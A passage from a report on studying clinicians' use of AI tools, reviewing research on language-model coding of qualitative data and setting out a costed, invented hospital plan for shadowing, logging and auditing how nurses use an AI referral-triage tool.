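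Field notes may be harder still for language models to annotate. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals. The best average F1 score was 0.41, where 1 means finding every instance with no false alarms. The best models scored above 0.60 on explicit features such as dancing and below 0.30 on features that needed interpretation. In a smaller test, human coders also missed about half the instances. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so a research team should try a current one on its own notes before ruling it out.

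Ronaghi and colleagues show how much work a careful AI method involves. Their model relied too heavily on examples in the questions, so they asked each question with and without them. It also favoured positive accounts, so they added questions about barriers. They required a quotation for every point and used a script to check that it appeared in the transcript. Even then, the model often presented one person's view as true of a whole health centre, and the researchers kept returning to the transcripts. AI did save time on a separate task, combining summaries from different centres, but the estimated savings of 30% and 55% come from one researcher each.

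In a test on teacher interviews, *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) found that repeated runs of the model helped to identify unstable coding decisions, which can help people decide what to check. A mistake that the model makes every time will still look stable, so people should also read some passages that it labelled consistently. Building and testing such a system could easily take longer than coding 20 interviews by hand, but it makes more sense for several hundred.

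### A plan for one hospital department

In this invented department, 20 nurses enter details from referral letters into an AI tool, which marks each referral as urgent or routine. Each nurse works one four-hour session a week and handles about ten referrals in it, so the department handles about 10,000 a year.

A researcher first shadows ten sessions with different nurses, covering about 100 referrals. If a behaviour occurs in 6% of referrals, spread evenly among the nurses, and she notices half the instances, she has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Suppose she learns that nurses sometimes phone the patient's doctor to test a recommendation, and that some change "weight loss" from "unknown" to "yes" and resubmit the referral to get "urgent".

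The engineers now know to save every version of each entry, along with the time, the recommendation and the tool's version. The log covers all referrals. In a random tenth of them, the nurse is also asked for their own judgement before seeing the recommendation.

After six months, the department uses the log to choose what to audit, much as the FAA suggests that airlines focus their audits on routes where other data show problems. Three observers attend 30 sessions and complete a form for each of about 300 referrals. Twenty sessions cover every nurse once, and the other ten are at times of the week when resubmissions are most common. The department should calculate overall rates only from those 20, because the other ten would inflate them. A second observer joins five sessions to test how often the observers agree.

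Finally, an interviewer replays one odd case with each nurse, such as a resubmission, a long pause or an abandoned first judgement. The whole plan costs 828 hours, or about 21 full-time weeks:

| Stage | Study team's hours | Nurses' hours | Main components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 50 | 20 | 25 hours of legal review and 25 of planning; a one-hour meeting for all the nurses |
| Shadowing | 100 | 3 | 40 hours of observation, 40 of notes, 20 of analysis |
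| Log | 140 | 3 | 80 hours of engineering, 60 of analysis; first judgements at 10 seconds each |
| Audit | 300 | 5 | 140 hours of observation, 60 of training, 58 of write-ups, 42 of analysis |
| Interviews | 192 | 15 | 15 hours of interviews, 20 of preparation, 57 of transcription, 100 of coding |
| Total | 782 | 46 | |

Most of these figures are estimates. The training time follows the FAA's guidance, the transcription time follows Barrett and colleagues' rate for corrected drafts, and the coding time follows the pace in Ronaghi and colleagues' study, with four topics per interview. The audit takes about an hour per referral and the log less than a minute.

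The plan would still miss a lot. If a behaviour occurs in 0.5% of referrals, or 50 times a year, the audit has only about a 53% chance of catching it at least once, assuming that observers notice half the instances. A nurse who already knows which answers produce "urgent" can enter them the first time, so the log will contain no changed answers. Someone from another hospital could check for this by re-entering 100 referrals from the original letters, which would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each.

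The plan would reveal silent non-use only for the nurses as a group. If their first judgements differ from the tool's recommendation in 100 of the 1,000 referrals that require a first judgement, each nurse would average five such cases, too few to describe anyone's habits. It also does not follow patients, so it cannot show whether the nurses were right to ignore the tool.

### Order and repetition

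Shadowing should come before log design because a log records only the events its designers thought to include. A designer who had never watched the comparison runs in Allegheny County, for example, might save only the last run or count every rerun as gaming. But if the software already keeps a log, the hospital should preserve the records from before the shadowing began, since they show how nurses worked when no one was watching.

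The three years between airline audits give managers time to act on the results, but the FAA also suggests considering an audit after a change such as a merger or the arrival of new aircraft. Regional Express was formed by a merger, and its crews had flown together for more than a year before the audit. According to Eames-Brown, the airline wanted to find remaining differences in working habits that formal checks usually miss.

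A new version of an AI model is a similar change, because nurses may keep looking for the old version's mistakes and overlook new ones. Before installing it, the hospital can run 500 old referrals through both versions. If the recommendations barely differ, watching the log may be enough. If they differ for 5% or more of the referrals, the hospital could observe ten sessions, some in the first weeks and the rest a few months later, once habits have had time to settle.

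Staff turnover also makes results out of date. If a fifth of the nurses leave each year, regardless of how long they have worked there, only about half of those in the first audit will remain after three years. The department may lose the informal checks that the departing nurses used. A reasonable rule would be to repeat the observation when a quarter of the nurses are new, or sooner if the department loses the people who train the others. Both thresholds are judgements. A sudden change in the log that a software update can't explain would also justify repeating the observation earlier.
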